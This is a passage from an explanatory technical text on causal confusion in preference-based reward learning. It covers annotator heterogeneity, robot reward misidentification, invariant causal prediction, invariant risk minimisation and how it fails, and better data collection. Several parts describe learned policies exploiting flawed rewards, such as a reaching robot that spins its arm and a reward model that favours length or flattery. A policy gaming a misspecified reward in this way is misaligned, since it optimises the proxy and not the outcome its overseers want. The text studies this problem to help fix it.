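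Hidden differences between annotators can distort the scores even if everyone judges the same prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over such differences amounts to a *Borda count*, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs therefore gives B the highest score, even though most annotators prefer A to B.

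### Causes missing from the input

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had already studied similar failures in robotics. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. They labeled the comparisons with a known reward function, so they could also train policies on the true reward.

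| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On every task, the learned reward gave the failing policy trained on it a higher score than the successful policy, so poor policy training did not cause the failures. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement had correlated slightly with reward in the training data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the result.

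The same remedy did not help with feeding, where the main error involved a feature that ought to affect the reward. The spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth rather than the distance, so it gave higher scores to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A specification graph with the correct arrows would not exclude this error, because an arrow from position to reward doesn't specify the shape of the effect.

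Tien and colleagues then removed the food from the reward model's inputs while still labelling the comparisons according to what happened to it. The policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food first. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information caused the failure by distorting the reward model, which put too much weight on the spoon's position and on joint movements unrelated to the task.

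These were small networks, so the failure rates don't carry over to language models. But a language model's reward model can have a similar problem. If annotators look up an answer's citations but the reward model receives only the text, whether the citations exist is a hidden cause of the labels.

### Testing for causes across environments

Data collected under several different conditions, called *environments*, can sometimes distinguish causal graphs that fit a single dataset equally well. If annotators reward quality, the effect of quality on their ratings should stay the same when a different chatbot writes the answers. The correlation between length and ratings may well change, however, because it depends on how each chatbot writes.

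Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They assume that the target is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, with the same weights and the same distribution of noise in every environment. The analyst then

1. lists every possible set of features, including the empty set;
2. tests, for each set, whether its relation to the target is the same in all environments;
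3. keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes.

A quick version of the second step fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

For example, suppose the same people rate answers from two chatbots, and their ratings equal quality plus noise. Chatbot A's answers have an average quality of 0, and their length equals quality plus noise. Chatbot B's answers have an average quality of 1 but are terser, so their length equals quality minus 1 plus noise. (Length is in standardised units.)

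| Set of features | Difference between chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average rating is 0 for A and 1 for B | Fails |
| Length | Answers of average length get 0 for A and 1 for B | Fails |
| Quality | None | Passes |
| Quality and length | None, and length has a weight of zero | Passes |

Quality is the only feature in both passing sets, so the method identifies it as a cause. If nobody had measured quality, both remaining sets would fail, and the analyst could at least tell that a cause was missing.

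If the test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the method has at most a 5% chance of selecting any feature that is not a direct cause. This holds because the true set of causes passes the test at least 95% of the time, and when it passes, any feature common to all the passing sets must belong to it. With only one environment, the empty set also passes, so the method selects no causes, however large the dataset.

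The analyst doesn't have to know what differs between the environments, as long as the differences don't change the target's own equation. Two chatbots judged by the same people could meet this condition. If the environments are instead two groups of annotators, and one group likes long answers while the other doesn't, the label has a different equation in each environment, and the test may reject every set, including the correct one.

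Analysts can also split a single dataset into environments using any variable that the target doesn't affect. For example, they could split by prompt topic if someone chose the topic before the rating, but not by whether the response won.

Listing every set of features soon becomes impractical, since 20 features already give more than a million sets. The method also doesn't help with the specification graph, because flattery that annotators everywhere enjoy will probably pass the test.

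### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs measured features such as length and quality, while a reward model starts from raw text. In 2019, Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which learns the features as well. A representation φ summarises the input, and a predictor w turns the summary into an output. Training minimises the total error

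Σ R_e(w ∘ φ)

over environments e, on the condition that w is the best possible predictor for φ in each environment separately. A summary that includes an unstable feature would call for a different predictor in each environment, which breaks the condition.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, repeats an example from the original paper that fits ratings well. Suppose quality affects an annotator's rating, and the rating affects how warm the annotator's written comment is. The rating equals quality plus noise, and warmth equals the rating plus noise with variance 1. The variances of quality and of the noise in the rating are both 1 in one environment and both 4 in another. Predicting the rating from quality alone gives quality a weight of 1 in both. Predicting it from quality and warmth together gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in the first environment, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second.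 Ordinary training uses both features because that lowers the error, whereas IRM should keep only quality. (The strict test of Peters and colleagues would reject even quality here, because the noise in the rating also changes.)

Finding the best predictor for every candidate representation is too slow, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty. It fixes the predictor at w = 1 and minimises

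Σ [ R_e(φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if slightly stretching or shrinking all the outputs would not reduce the error in that environment. For a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, the squared term works out as

( E_e[ Δ · σ(−Δ) ] )²

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. Each dataset would therefore add one requirement, that the score gaps be neither too large nor too small overall.

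### How the penalty fails

That requirement is weaker than it looks. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study a task in which the label and two features each take the value 1 or −1. The stable feature differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The unstable one differs 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives each predictor's error, measured as half the average squared difference between its prediction and the label.

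| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with only the scaling condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third predictor meets the scaling condition exactly, but it relies on the unstable feature even more than the predictor from ordinary training does. Adding training environments in which the unstable feature disagrees less than 28% of the time would not change the third predictor.

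In the task that originally motivated IRM, the stable feature is the weaker signal, disagreeing with the label 25% of the time, while the unstable feature disagrees only 10% or 20% of the time. The scaling condition is enough to find the right predictor in that task, with a test error of 0.375 compared with 0.985 for ordinary training. Good preference data would probably look more like the failing case, with quality predicting most labels and length predicting somewhat fewer. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss, which reward models use.

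Sampling error is another problem, because even a stable relation looks slightly different in each environment when the dataset is finite. In an example with three environments, changing the rates of disagreement by half a percentage point or less left a predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ can tolerate such noise, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ. The right invariant features may not be enough either, because several predictors can be invariant, and the one with the lowest training error may do worse in other environments.

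Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski describe another failure in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). As Kamath and colleagues summarise it, a predictor can nearly optimise IRMv1's objective and nearly match true IRM on the training environments, yet do no better than ordinary training on distant ones. This happens when the training environments barely overlap, so the representation can memorise each one. A reward model could similarly behave well on text that resembles its training datasets but go back to rewarding length on unfamiliar text, including the responses a policy discovers during training.

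Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now writes that the evidence for its superiority over ordinary training was limited. One reason given is that each label supplies only a few bits of information, which leaves too many possible mechanisms. Lopez-Paz suggests looking for invariance in language models' written reasoning instead, but offers only a sketch, without experiments. Someone, or the model itself, would also have to choose the environments, and there is no general method for doing so.

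### Annotators and datasets as environments

The applications of IRM closest to reward learning don't involve language models. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies an IRM penalty to rewards inferred from expert behaviour. In a small grid world, three groups of experts supplied 400, 25 and 3 demonstrations. Training without the penalty overfitted to these demonstrations, while training with it recovered a reward that accounted for the groups' different routes. *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (2025) treats different kinds of user behaviour as environments and uses IRM to learn the preferences they share.

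Two other recent papers address varied annotators without looking for invariant features. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the average over annotators or groups with a measure of risk, so that a response's value also depends on how much people disagree about it. *PrefMoE* (2026) gives a reward model several expert components and a router that chooses among them. On simulated control tasks, its performance barely changed as the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 with the total number of comparisons fixed, while three other methods got worse. Both approaches may cope better with disagreement, but neither shows which features caused the labels.

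Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave learning from multiple datasets to future work, and HH-RLHF illustrates why it would be difficult. If a developer treated its two parts as separate environments, labellers would tend to prefer refusals in one and reject them in the other. Penalising relations that change between environments could teach the reward model to recognise when a refusal suits the request, but it could equally teach the model to ignore refusals. Until someone tests such a penalty on reward models for language models, developers have better reason to spend money on collecting more informative labels.

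### Data that would decide

*Randomised prompts* remove the arrow from an annotator's aim to the prompt, and even a modest number of them would help. In the HH-RLHF experiment, increasing the share of mismatched comparisons from zero to 10% raised the adversarial model's accuracy on them from 53.5% to 58.9%, more than half of the improvement available from full randomisation. The base model gained only one point, so the extra data helped most when combined with a suitable model. Random assignment has a drawback when prompts call for expertise, because a lay reader may be unable to judge the answer to a specialist's question.

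*Controlled feature changes* break the correlations between features of the responses. In the example at the start of this section, one reward model gave points only for quality and the other also gave points for length. If annotators compare an answer with a version padded by one unit, the first model predicts they will choose the padded version 50% of the time, and the second predicts 73%. About 100 of these choices would be enough to distinguish the two models, which no number of the original comparisons could do.

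Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend such experiments, balanced across groups of annotators and concentrated where the reward model is least certain. They propose measuring the *average marginal component effect*, which is how often annotators choose the response with a feature when the two responses otherwise match. This tests people in the same way that an audit tests a reward model, and imperfect rewrites cause the same problems. Some combinations of features may also be impossible to write, such as a full account of a complicated subject in ten words.

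*Stated reasons* narrow the possible graphs without a new experiment for every feature. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people which features decided their choice and treats the others as unimportant. If someone chooses between two mushrooms by spice level and colour, the developer can swap the mushrooms' other features and keep the same label, which creates new training pairs without more annotation. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* instead uses reasons to guide the representation. Annotators' stated reasons are not always their true ones, so a developer should check a sample against controlled changes. If an annotator cites accuracy but switches to whichever version contains flattery, the labelling graph needs an arrow from flattery to the label.

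*Records of annotators' aims* let the developer adjust for a cause that would otherwise be hidden. The simplest source is the instructions each annotator received. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest inferring aims from explanations, demographic details or earlier conversations, but an inferred aim may be wrong, and collecting personal details raises privacy concerns. Even a perfect record does not help if each aim occurs with only one kind of prompt, as in the original HH-RLHF data, so the developer should record aims and randomise some prompts in the same round of data collection.
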